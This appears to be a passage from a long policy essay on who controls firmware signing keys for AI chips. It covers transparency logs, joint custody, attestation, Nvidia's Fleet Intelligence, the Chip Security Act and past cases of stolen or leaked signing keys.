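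An untrusted designer can still sign updates, so the paper proposes revoking its key and perhaps letting the inspecting side approve firmware instead. That would reassure the inspectors but give the inspected side a new reason to worry, which is an argument for joint custody. Because the designer is untrusted, inspectors would also have to take apart a random sample of chips, layer by layer, to confirm that they match the published design and that the design has no back door. Otherwise, an open-source root of trust could be present on the chip without controlling it.

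The maker's list of genuine chips is another weak point, because the maker could add a fake device's public key and then produce any attestation it liked. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring the factory publish its own list, so that outsiders can compare the lists.

### A public record of releases

Outsiders cannot tell from a reproducible build or an attestation whether the custodian has signed other files. To show what it has signed, the custodian can enter every release in a transparency log, a public list designed so that nobody can alter or delete an entry unnoticed.

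Most of these logs use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one remains, called the root. With four releases, the tree is

h12 = hash(h1, h2), h34 = hash(h3, h4), root = hash(h12, h34).

The operator proves that release 3 is in the log by supplying h4 and h12. The owner hashes release 3 to get h3, calculates h34 and then the root, and compares that root with the published one. The proof grows slowly with the log. Google archived its first log of Android apps in 2026 with 1,797,152 entries, and a proof for a log of that size needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

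An AI chip that received four updates a year for eight years would need only 32 log entries, so owners could read the whole list. The log's main benefit would be to give every owner and every state the same list.

Google introduced its log for Pixel phones in October 2021, according to The Hacker News (2026). It covers factory images for the Pixel 6 and later. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* explains that adding an entry is separate from signing, so a thief with the signing key could produce a valid image but would still have to get it into the log. If the thief failed to do so, anyone who received the image could check the log and find no entry for it.

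In May 2026 Google extended the scheme to its own Android apps and to parts of the operating system that update separately. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* describes a signature as evidence of where software came from and a log entry as evidence that the company meant to release it. But apps last updated before 1 May do not appear in the log, according to Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks*. A chip maker that started a log late would have the same gap, because its older firmware would have valid signatures but no log entries. It could close the gap by raising the rollback counter past the last unlogged version.

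A Pixel log entry contains only a release name and a hash, so users who find their image in the log are still relying on Google's own audits of what the software does. In the hypothetical case, version 8 would have a valid entry because the custodian intended to release it. Owners would also need published source code to discover the wider report.

The operator could also show one owner a different log from everyone else's. Independent witnesses can prevent this by signing each new root only after checking that it extends the previous one. Third parties already check the Pixel log. Google says only that it plans to connect the app log to a public witness network, although davek, who helped announce that log, describes it as independently witnessed.

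Rival states would make good witnesses for an AI chip log. If each root needed signatures from three of five witnesses, at least one witness would have to sign both of any two conflicting logs, just as at least one approver would have to double-sign. The witnesses should also use different signature algorithms. Google signs its current app log with Ed25519 and signed the archived one with P-256, but both use 256-bit elliptic curves, whose security is now in doubt.

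### An update for one customer

Suppose the custodian sends version 8 only to the hypothetical company and sends every other customer a version with the same repair but without the wider report. The other customers' checks all succeed, and only the company could discover that its chips are running a file with no entry in the log.

Google says its log makes any such "one-off" version detectable, and davek lists secret court orders among the threats the log guards against. But someone still has to check, and few users will, because checking a Google app thoroughly means connecting the phone to a computer and running developer tools. Checking would be much easier in a data centre, where an operator could have its own server check every chip's attestation against the log each day.

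The custodian could avoid an unlogged file by putting the targeting inside the public release. All customers would receive the same version 8, but it would send the wider report only from chips whose hashed serial numbers matched a stored list. A reviewer could see the comparison in the source code but could not tell which customers it targeted. A strict reviewer would reject any code that treated some customers' chips differently.

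Operating licences make that rule harder to apply, because each one names a single chip. A licence with room for extra instructions would let someone target a customer without changing the firmware. Designers would have to ensure that a licence can carry only permission to run and a few fixed fields, such as the minimum firmware version.

### Closed code and hidden functions

A chip maker may keep its firmware secret or encrypt it to stop competitors from copying it. Attestation and a log could then prove that every customer has the same version 8, but not what that version reports. That still protects a customer from being singled out for a different version. To find out what the firmware reports, states could send experts to read the code under confidentiality rules and publish only its hash. Petrie and Aarne want an open-source guarantee processor, which would let outsiders read the code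 for the checks it runs.

Open source code can also conceal a function. Version 8 could contain a small, deliberate error in how it handles replies from a landmark server, instead of openly adding a report. A specially written reply would then overwrite part of the chip's memory and change what the chip sends. A reviewer who found the error would probably take it for an accident, and the history of Linux suggests that reviewers miss many accidental errors.

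Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification, could rule out some of these errors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes it as laborious for complex software but predicts that AI will reduce the effort. AI tools have already found firmware flaws that human reviewers missed. But the specification would have to cover what the chip is allowed to report, or a program could meet it and still leak data.

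### Firmware that falsifies its own attestation

An attestation is only as reliable as the code that produces it. Suppose the permanent start-up code checks the signature on the next stage but does not measure it, leaving that stage to measure everything, including itself. A custodian could sign a malicious stage that loads version 8 but reports version 7's measurements in the attestation. The chip's genuine key would then sign a false attestation, which would match both the log and the reference value.

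Sadri Sinaki and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody can make the hardware sign false measurements. This is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about the cloud provider, but less so when the suspect is the custodian, who may be able to sign new firmware for the component that holds the attestation key.

Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* reflects a similar limit. Its simple check asks the phone for its own hash, but for the highest confidence, the page tells users to download the image to a computer, check it there and then install it. The owner of an AI chip could check an update the same way, but a foreign state could not, because the owner's staff install the firmware.

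Designers can make attestations harder to fake by having permanent code measure the next firmware stage before running it and deny that stage access to the attestation key. Otherwise, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors may have to scan the memory that stores the firmware, ideally only the part that holds the first stage.

If a custodian changed the firmware on the company's whole fleet, examining one chip would be enough to detect it. If it changed only 100 of the company's 10,000 chips, inspectors who examined 200 at random would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one changed chip. At $30,000 per chip, this would cost $6 million in hardware if the examination destroyed the chips.

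The firmware could also change between checks. A custodian that did not advance the rollback counter could install version 8 for one day and then restore version 7. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes either a hardware counter that goes up whenever the chip runs without the approved firmware, or sending the chip attestation requests at random times and requiring quick answers. Frequent requests may be impossible in data centres with no outside connection.

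### Proving that nobody signed

A signature proves that a custodian's key signed a file. But Petrie and Aarne observe that a custodian accused of secretly signing another file would probably need evidence from every device that holds its key to disprove the accusation.

If each device kept a tamper-proof list of everything it had signed and could attest to that list, a custodian with one device and two backups would have to produce three lists to account for every signature made with the key. Outsiders still couldn't rule out a fourth copy of the key unless the original device had generated the key internally and recorded every export. If a backup were lost, they could never confirm that the record of signatures was complete.

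Requiring several signatures makes it easier to prove that the custodians did not approve a file. Under a k-of-n rule, only n − k + 1 custodians need to prove they did not sign it, because the rest are too few to have approved it. This is the same number that can block an update, which is three under a 3-of-5 rule and one under 5-of-5. This holds for multi-signatures but not for a threshold key, because anyone who had once assembled the whole key could have signed alone.

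A log can remove the need to prove that no secretly signed update exists, if the chips refuse to run updates that aren't in the log. Documentation hosted by Unplugged describes a version of this designed by Android's developers. Each update file includes proof that it is in the log, and the device checks that proof with a stored public key, either at start-up or before installing the update. If an AI chip made the same check, a secretly signed file that wasn't in the log would not run. To get it to run, an attacker would have to deceive the log's operator and witnesses as well as sign the file.

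### Exposing misuse or preventing it

If only people check the log, they discover misuse after it has begun. If the hypothetical company discovered version 8 a day after the monthly reports went out, it could complain, sue or disconnect its chips, but it could not get the 10,000 reports back. The risk of being caught may still deter a custodian, and Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023) relies partly on this deterrent.

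Joint custody can stop an update before any chip runs it, but only if enough custodians object.

| Misuse | Public log | Joint custody |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with one key signs a secret version | Exposes it if an owner checks | Stops it |
| One custodian signs a version for one customer | Exposes it if that customer checks | Stops it |
| Enough custodians openly approve a wider report | Makes it public, and published source shows the change | Does not stop it |
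| A public release contains a hidden function | Preserves the file for later investigation | Stops it only if reviewers find the function |
| Firmware falsifies its own attestation | Misses it unless someone inspects the chip | Stops it only if reviewers find the change |

The two methods work well together because they fail in different circumstances. If the custodians all want the same data, they have no reason to block one another, but a log still lets owners and courts see what they approved.

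A waiting period would give owners time to act on that information. Chips could refuse any update until it had been in the log for 14 days, with witnesses certifying the date. But if the update repaired a security flaw, the published code would show attackers the flaw two weeks before any chip could install the fix. If repairs and scope changes had separate keys, designers could delay only changes to the reporting program and let other repairs take effect at once.

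## Current practice: the chip maker signs

Nvidia signs the firmware for its own GPUs. Customers cannot install firmware of their own on those chips, and they have no vote on the updates Nvidia releases. The volunteers who write Nouveau, an open-source Linux driver, ran into this when Nvidia began requiring signed firmware on its second-generation Maxwell chips in 2014. Their own firmware would not run without Nvidia's signature, so their driver could not raise the chips' clock speeds. (The certificates that thieves stole from Nvidia in 2022 were for Windows software rather than GPU firmware.)

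Nvidia recently widened what some customers must report about their AI chips by making a monitoring program a condition of doing business. Joint custody of the firmware signing key would not have stopped this, because Nvidia did not need the key to do it.

### What a customer can check

Nvidia's customers can confirm that a GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware, but they depend on Nvidia at every step. Nvidia explained the process when it released its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, to all customers. A program on the server sends the GPU's signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service, which checks them against Nvidia's reference values and returns a pass or fail.

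A pass is useful to a customer who worries about a thief or a dishonest data-centre technician, but not to one who worries about Nvidia. In the hypothetical case, version 8 would pass as soon as the custodian published a reference value for it. Nvidia publishes source code for its Linux kernel driver but supplies the GPU's firmware as binary files, so an outside laboratory cannot rebuild the firmware from source and compare the result with those files.

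Customers can decline an update because today's GPUs don't need a licence to keep running, but they may become less free to do so. Nvidia says its daily integrity check confirms that each GPU's configuration is up to date and has not been tampered with. Nvidia supplies the reference values for the check, so it could make old versions fail. An owner who didn't have to show anyone the result could ignore a failure, but a cloud provider that had to show a regulator a clean result would in effect have to update.

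Nvidia gives customers more control over another product, its network adapters, which are the cards that connect servers to each other. Nvidia's *Secure Firmware Update* explains how customers can sign adapter firmware with their own keys. The customer writes up to eight public keys into the firmware file, can add a list of forbidden versions, and signs the result. A card accepts the file if its current firmware recognises the signer's key.

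Under that rule, the card's existing firmware has to trust the customer's key before the customer can install anything, so the first handover presumably needs approval from someone whose key the firmware already trusts. Afterwards, the customer could leave Nvidia's key off the list and become the only approver, but would still be signing Nvidia's code without seeing its source.

The signing tool can also attach two signatures to one file, one made with a 2,048-bit key and the other with a 4,096-bit key. This lets cards with older and newer firmware install the same file, but it is not joint approval. The adapters do show that Nvidia can let customers sign firmware when it wants to, which makes it hard to argue that GPUs lack this option for technical reasons.

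### The owner's signature in Caliptra

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, in 2022. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes how it starts. Permanent code checks a signed manifest, a file that identifies the next two stages of Caliptra's firmware, and then checks both stages against it. The chip maker must always sign the manifest. If the chip holds a hash of an owner's public key, the permanent code requires the owner's signature too.

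Caliptra already ships in production chips, according to MacDonald and colleagues. But a company's support for the project does not mean that a particular AI chip uses it, and Nvidia's account of GPU attestation mentions only Nvidia's own root of trust. Buyers have to ask whether each product uses Caliptra and whether its maker has switched on the owner's check.

Where the check is on, the owner can veto changes to the code that measures and attests to everything else. A custodian would then need the owner's signature to make the root of trust report version 7 while the chip ran version 8. The owner still needs the maker's signature to install a different version.

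The veto does not automatically cover the rest of the chip. An AI chip has other processors with their own firmware, including the code that would count operations or write a monthly report. Caliptra 2.0 adds a separate control unit that receives updates for those processors, and chip makers can choose to apply the owner's check there too.

OpenTitan, an open-source security chip that ships in Chromebooks, splits signing between the maker and the owner. The maker signs the lowest updatable layer of firmware. That layer authenticates the firmware that the owner signs and keeps it away from the most sensitive parts of the device. The owner can run its own code and transfer the chip to a new owner. An AI chip could use this design only if the reporting program were in the maker-signed layer, because otherwise the owner could delete the report.

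MacDonald and colleagues also give evidence of how often a root of trust needs repairs. They used AI agents to search the code of Caliptra, OpenTitan and a third project, and maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security-relevant bugs, including 37 in the last stage of Caliptra's firmware. An earlier bug made Caliptra accept certain commands without checking whether the sender was authorized to issue them, which could let an attacker read or write memory directly.

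An owner who vetoed every update would keep all of these flaws. But Caliptra's source code is public, so the owner can read a proposed repair before signing it. Nvidia's GPU customers must decide whether to install a repair without seeing its source code.

### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional service for keeping large groups of GPUs healthy. It runs on the server and is not GPU firmware. The data-centre operator installs an open-source program, called an agent, that reads each machine's state and sends it to Nvidia's cloud. Operators see the results on a dashboard. The agent cannot change a GPU's settings, and the service is free.

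Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent collects. Some items describe the machine, and the agent sends them once or whenever they change: the server's name, its private and public internet addresses, the GPU's model, serial number and firmware version, and the disks' serial numbers. The agent also sends a continuing stream of readings, including clock speeds, temperatures, memory use and errors.

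Nvidia says the agent collects only telemetry and data about the machine's state. By that description, it sends no models or user data, and no workload fingerprints like those in version 8. Nvidia says the agent collects private addresses partly to group servers on the same internal network. Anyone with that grouping, the number of GPUs in each server and a record of their memory use could estimate how large a customer's clusters are (the other item that version 8 added) and when they are busy.

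How the service establishes location is less clear. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* tells customers to assign each server to a "compute zone", a label they choose, which might name a data centre or a country. A public internet address gives some independent evidence, but an operator can disguise it by sending traffic through another country. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reported that Nvidia had demonstrated a location feature only in private. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system uses communication delays as well as data from the servers.

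Timing has limits even when it works well. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that timing can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best. Light travels 20 miles and back in about 0.2 milliseconds, so that precision would require a nearby landmark server and equipment that adds very little delay. Even then, timing could not distinguish between neighbouring data centres or reveal who was renting the chip.

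A dishonest operator could also falsify much of the data. The operator controls the server and has the agent's source code, so it could modify the agent to send invented readings. Attestation protects the GPU's identity and firmware measurements, because the GPU signs those itself. But Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the service relies on what the server sends.

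Nvidia receives the data first. Customers can set how long the service keeps it, and the default is 365 days. Nvidia also plans to collect anonymous fault signals from all its users to help predict failures.

Customers can download a signed list of their GPUs from Nvidia to give to auditors. Nvidia's *Reports* explains that the signature proves that the service produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature cannot prove that the readings behind the list were true. Nvidia does not put these signatures in a public transparency log, so outsiders have no public record to show whether it signed two different lists for the same day. Nvidia designed the service to regenerate old reports byte for byte, so outsiders could ask for the list again, but the second copy would also come from Nvidia.

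### Wider reporting by contract

In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring some customers to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to register with the service to become official Nvidia partners, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require all non-US neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use the service. It said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and would let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.

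Voltgrid News noted that the announcement gave no start date, no list of the chips it covered, and no explanation of what would happen to a company that refused. The announcement also did not specify whether BIS would get data outside audits.

Even so, neoclouds outside the United States will now have to send Nvidia this data, which customers could choose whether to send a year earlier. An American regulator will also be able to use it. The change did not require Nvidia to add any items to the list or sign any GPU firmware.

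Nvidia could put pressure on customers without the power to shut down their chips, because they want more chips and it can decline their next order. For *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a reseller with a base in Malaysia. New American rules require an export licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, and Rudometkin said his company would gladly adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approved.

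If the five custodians in the hypothetical case had refused to sign version 8, the chip maker could still have asked for the cluster size in its next sales contract and collected it through a program on the server. A contract has a more limited reach than a signing key, but none of the safeguards that designers have proposed for the key apply to it.

| | Contract that requires a monitoring program | Signed firmware |
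|---|---|---|
| Chips affected | Those of customers who still need the supplier | All that install the update |
| What the owner can inspect | The program's source code and output, if published | Whatever the custodian publishes |
| How the owner can refuse | Remove the program and risk losing future supplies | Decline the update, if the chip allows it |
| Can the owner falsify the report? | Yes, except for items the GPU signs | Only by defeating the chip's security |
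| Effect of joint custody | None | Stops the update unless enough custodians approve |

Smugglers are unlikely to sign such a contract, which limits its value for enforcement. It is more useful against a legitimate cloud provider that secretly sells some of its chips, because the provider would have to explain the missing machines or fake their reports. That may be why Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites in person.

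An honest owner has less to worry about from the contract than from firmware, because the owner knows about the demand, can read the agent's code, and can measure what leaves the server. Tenants are worse off because the cloud provider accepts terms that they may never see. To protect owners and tenants properly, a limit on reporting scope would have to cover sales contracts as well as firmware. A law could do this by naming the permitted data and recipients, regardless of how the supplier collects the data.

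### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The Chip Security Act would give this kind of reporting a legal basis, but as of 5 December 2026 it is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions of that bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by October. Rehman expected the final text in December.

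Two other measures are competing for inclusion in the same bill. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott's endorsement on 3 December was his first signal of support for the group, and Politico, as quoted by Political Wire, called it significant.

Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who leads the bill in the House, offered a detailed version in June, apparently for the defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) does not address signing keys, who may approve a firmware update, or how a custodian should protect a key. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and chip designers would supply it, so Nvidia would presumably continue to sign firmware alone.

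Several clauses would still affect the key holder's power. The text does not direct Commerce to mandate any location check that requires physical changes to the hardware. If Commerce wants the chips to report their own location, that clause favours doing so through software and firmware.

Under another clause, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require kill switches or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. This wording does not forbid Commerce from requiring such features, and a later clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers.

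Commerce would also begin assessing possible improvements within two years of the law's passage, and could then require stronger mechanisms. These rules would apply to chips when a company exports or transfers them, so the law would not require updates to chips already in a customer's data centre. But a chip maker that released the same firmware to all its customers would add the new reporting to older chips too.

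Commerce could put the data in a central register of every exported chip's location and current user, and could compel designers, sellers and others to supply the information. The privacy clauses are mostly about procedure. Commerce would have to consult privacy experts, explain how the rules work in countries with data-protection laws, and give priority to confidentiality and cybersecurity when it develops stronger mechanisms. The text sets no limit on what a chip may report, how long Commerce may keep the information or which other agencies may see it.

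The June text gives Commerce more discretion than the committee's version. In the March text that Rehman quotes, the final rule "includes" a duty to notify BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, while in the June text it "may include" that duty. Chip makers would also have time to prepare. If the president signed the bill before the end of 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its recommendations by mid-2027 and issue a final rule by the end of that year.

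The requirements would cover chips abroad but not those in the United States. A company in Singapore might have to report to an American agency about its chips, while a competitor in Texas could run the same model without reporting.

### Arguments over tracking and backdoors

The bill's sponsors argue that the United States cannot export advanced chips safely without knowing where they go. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the committee's chair, Brian Mast, said that exporters need confidence that the chips will not reach the Chinese military. The original bill's text in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act* (2025) also suggests that better detection of smuggling could let the government relax some controls and allow larger shipments to more partner countries.

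In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group that includes Nvidia, called the mandates "potentially infeasible," new and untested. Representative Foster, however, recalls that Nvidia's representatives told him in private talks, "yeah, of course we can do this," but put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

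Both may be right. Reporting a location is easy when customers cooperate, and judging by Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia can already do it. Producing a report that a determined smuggler cannot fake is much harder. The association also represents companies with less experience of this than Nvidia. Its objection is stronger against a rule that assumes reliable evidence from every chip than against the June text, which allows a choice of audits and software checks.

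Foster intends to go further in 2027, with a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. If the chips enforced that licence, as in Petrie's design, the firmware key would become far more important, because whoever held it could replace the licensing body's public key.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips but published no evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied that the chip had one and argued that building in backdoors or kill switches would give hackers a way to attack its customers.

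Nvidia repeated the denial when it announced Fleet Intelligence that December, writing that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". The denial is consistent with a monitoring program that runs on the server. In the same announcement, Nvidia described the service as "opt-in", but less than a year later it was making the service mandatory for neoclouds abroad. A Chinese buyer could reasonably doubt that the company's other assurances will last.

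Chinese officials have also objected to the legislation itself. In July, they criticised the plan to put the three measures into the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Nvidia's denial covers only the chips as they are now, and a later update might add new functions. Published source code for the reporting functions, or a chip that required the owner's signature to change them, would give a Chinese owner a way to check Nvidia's claims. Either would also help Nvidia, which currently has to ask two rival governments to trust it without proof.

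## The record of stolen, leaked and misused signing power

There is no public case of anyone using a firmware signing key to expand what AI chips report. The nearest evidence comes from PCs, phones and other devices whose makers have lost control of their signing keys, been ordered to use them, or used them in ways customers did not expect.

### Nvidia's stolen certificates

In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole about a terabyte of data from Nvidia, according to Venafi, a company that sells certificate-management software. Cybersecurity Dive (2022) reported that Nvidia discovered the attack on 23 February and confirmed a week later that the intruder was publishing company information. The leaked files included two certificates, with their private keys, that Nvidia had used to sign Windows drivers and programs.

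Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them. Microsoft had decided in 2015 that Windows would keep accepting drivers with certificates from before 29 July of that year, so that old devices would go on working. All the malware researchers had spotted used the certificate that expired in 2014, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) warned that the expiry dates did little to reduce the danger.

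Nobody published a count of the PCs at risk. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* explains that Microsoft revokes a certificate only after someone notices and reports malware signed with it. Someone had already signed a malicious driver with the Nvidia certificate by the time it was on the revoked list.

Lapsus$ also threatened to publish more of the stolen data unless Nvidia removed a limit on how fast its RTX 30 graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, according to Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security and*. The group had no GPU firmware key, so it tried to extort an update from Nvidia, which had one. Nvidia refused. A year earlier, though, it had accidentally lifted the limit on one model by releasing a test driver that contained internal development code.

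The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), a US government inquiry, describes Lapsus$ as a loose group that included several juveniles and did not rely on previously unknown software flaws. Lapsus$ and related groups searched their victims' systems for badly stored credentials, and found administrators' passwords in a spreadsheet and cloud access keys in a chat program. A custodian of AI chip keys would have to expect far more capable thieves than these.

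### Boot keys that nobody can revoke

In March 2023, a ransomware group stole 1.5 terabytes of data from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI and began publishing it when MSI did not pay, according to Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*. The data included keys for signing MSI's firmware files and keys for Boot Guard, an Intel feature that checks a PC's firmware before running it.

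Boot Guard works through a chain of keys:

1. The factory burns a hash of the computer maker's public key into fuses in the chipset.
2. At start-up, code signed by Intel checks a first signed file against that hash. The file identifies a second public key.
3. The second key signs another file, which contains the hash of the first block of firmware.
4. The computer runs the block if its hash matches.

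Anyone with the private keys can sign replacements for both files and start the computer with their own firmware. Rollback protection does not help, because a thief can give the new firmware any version number.

*Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), by the firmware security company Binarly, counted 57 products exposed through the firmware keys and 166 through the Boot Guard keys. Earlier reports, including Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years*, put the second figure at 116. MSI could not revoke the Boot Guard keys on computers it had already sold, because the hash is in the hardware and nobody can change it (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025, *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*). Those computers will remain exposed until their owners replace them.

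One of the keys leaked from MSI can unlock debugging functions, and it also turned up in devices from HP, Lenovo and three smaller companies. It was unclear who had generated the leaked Boot Guard keys. Intel said that MSI had, according to DecryptedTech's *Intel investigating MSI data breach and private code signing key theft*. But Binarly had found two computer makers using the same Boot Guard key from an earlier leak, and suspected that Intel was generating keys for its customers. Without knowing who created a key, outsiders can't be sure how many copies exist.

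That earlier leak, in 2022, came from LCFC, which makes Lenovo computers. Another followed in March 2025, when a researcher found private Boot Guard keys in a firmware update package from the laptop maker Clevo. Matrosov and Pagani list nine affected models sold under the Gigabyte and XPG brands, and one of those models had received new firmware the month before.

### Test keys in finished products

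In the PKfail case, many computer makers shipped firmware with a sample key that they were supposed to replace with their own. The key came in software kits that American Megatrends (AMI) sells to computer makers, who adapt them into their own firmware. It was a platform key, the key at the top of a PC's Secure Boot system, and its certificate carried the words "DO NOT TRUST". The firmware had no rule against a key with that label, as the CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains.

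Every company with a kit therefore had a copy of the private key. In January 2023 one of the keys appeared on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and stayed there until AMI had it removed in June. *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (Schneier, 2024) quotes a report that Binarly's researchers cracked the short password protecting the file.

Shipping products with untrusted test keys was an old and widespread practice. Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) cites a count of 813 such products. Matrosov and Pagani searched 80,000 firmware images and found test keys in about 10% of them, the earliest from May 2012 and the latest from June 2024. When Binarly let the public upload firmware for checking, 1,380 of 13,125 images contained untrusted test keys. Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) reports that some came from cash machines, payment terminals and voting machines.

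Unlike a Boot Guard hash, a platform key is stored in rewritable memory, so manufacturers could replace it with an update. CERT notified the first manufacturers on 23 May 2024, sixteen months after the key appeared on GitHub. By 2025 almost no new firmware had the fault, but older machines could still have it. Intel told CERT that its affected products were out of support, so owners had to change the key themselves with a tool from Microsoft and its partners. In January 2025 CERT still listed the status as unknown for nine of the fifteen companies it had contacted.

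Phoenix Technologies, a competitor of AMI, told CERT that every independent firmware supplier had at some point had a customer that shipped test keys. Supermicro signed part of the firmware for its servers' management controllers with a test key, and Matrosov and Pagani found the key still in use after they had reported it.

AMD made a related mistake in its processors. Google researchers discovered that they could construct microcode updates that AMD's chips would accept, without stealing anything. These updates alter how a processor carries out instructions. AMD's signature check depended on keeping a number secret, but the company had copied that number from an example in a public NIST document. It used the same number from its first generation of Zen processors through at least the fourth.

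### Revocation in practice

Even a device that can stop trusting a key or program needs someone to tell it to. PCs keep a list of forbidden start-up software. In July 2024 Microsoft added several modules that let attackers bypass Secure Boot to its list, but the industry body that maintained the common list did not. Matrosov and Pagani note that computers relying on the common list kept accepting these modules for about six months, even though attackers could look them up.

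Expiry dates have not been a reliable substitute. Matrosov and Pagani also examined an Intel-signed component that checks part of a PC's firmware, and found that 68% of the certificates in their collection had expired. This was harmless because the computers ignored the dates. If the computers had enforced them, as FlexHEG's expiring firmware would, a failure to renew certificates could have stopped many machines.

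A permanent list of approvers on an AI chip would have the same problem as MSI's fused keys, while a rewritable one would also let someone remove an honest approver.

One compromise is to burn hashes of several lists into the chip at the factory, with a fuse to disable each one. The custodians would start with the first list and move to the next after a theft. They would have to protect the unused reserve keys for years, and the chip would need a rule about who may blow a fuse. The number of replacements would also be fixed. *Automotive HSMs* describes this constraint in cars, which may stay on the road for 20 years with limited secure memory and a fixed number of key slots.

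### The order to Apple

A government may not need to steal a key if it can order the holder to sign. After a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, the FBI had a warrant to search an iPhone used by one of the attackers but did not have the passcode. The phone would erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On 16 February 2016, magistrate judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help by disabling the erasure and the limit on guesses, with custom software if necessary, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an archive of court cases. An iPhone runs only operating systems that Apple has signed, so the FBI needed Apple's signature as well as its engineers' work.

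The order concerned a single phone, and Apple could have tied the software to that phone's identifier. Apple refused in *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), arguing that the software could unlock any iPhone in someone's possession and that nobody could guarantee it would be used in only one case (reproduced in Gruber 2016). A signature that covered the identifier would have failed on other phones, so the technical risk was smaller than Apple suggested. But each new order would have required only a new identifier and signature, and the government was already pursuing Apple over another phone in New York.

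On 28 March, the U.S. Department of Justice told the court in its *Government's Status Report* (2016) that investigators had got into the phone and no longer needed Apple. The next day, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California cancelled the order and dismissed both sides' motions as moot in its *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016), so no court decided the matter. The dispute had lasted six weeks, and Apple never signed the software.

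In the New York case, however, Judge James Orenstein held on 29 February that the law the government relied on did not authorise it to compel Apple's help. The government appealed, but in April someone supplied the passcode, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist in the Execution*.

Joint custody could have changed the San Bernardino order, because Apple could not have complied alone if a custodian outside the United States also had to sign. But joint custody would not have protected the phone, since the government found a way in without any signature.

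### What governments can compel

American law is unsettled on whether a court can make a company write and sign software. Both 2016 cases turned on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. Under a 1977 Supreme Court decision, judges consider how closely the company is connected to the case, how burdensome the order would be, and whether the government needs the company's help. A chip maker could argue that it has little connection to a customer's conduct years after a sale. That argument would be weaker if the chip maker's firmware were still collecting reports from the chip. Congress could remove the doubt by passing a law that requires specific reporting functions.

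Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 explicitly lets a minister serve a telecommunications operator with a technical capability notice, which can require the operator to maintain the ability to remove encryption it has applied. A judicial commissioner has to approve the notice, and the recipient may not reveal it without permission. A 2024 amendment lets the government demand advance warning of product changes that would reduce its access. In February 2025, after newspapers reported that Apple had received a notice about its cloud backups, the company stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new British users. The act defines operators broadly, but the definition would fit a cloud company that rents out AI chips more easily than a company that only sells them.

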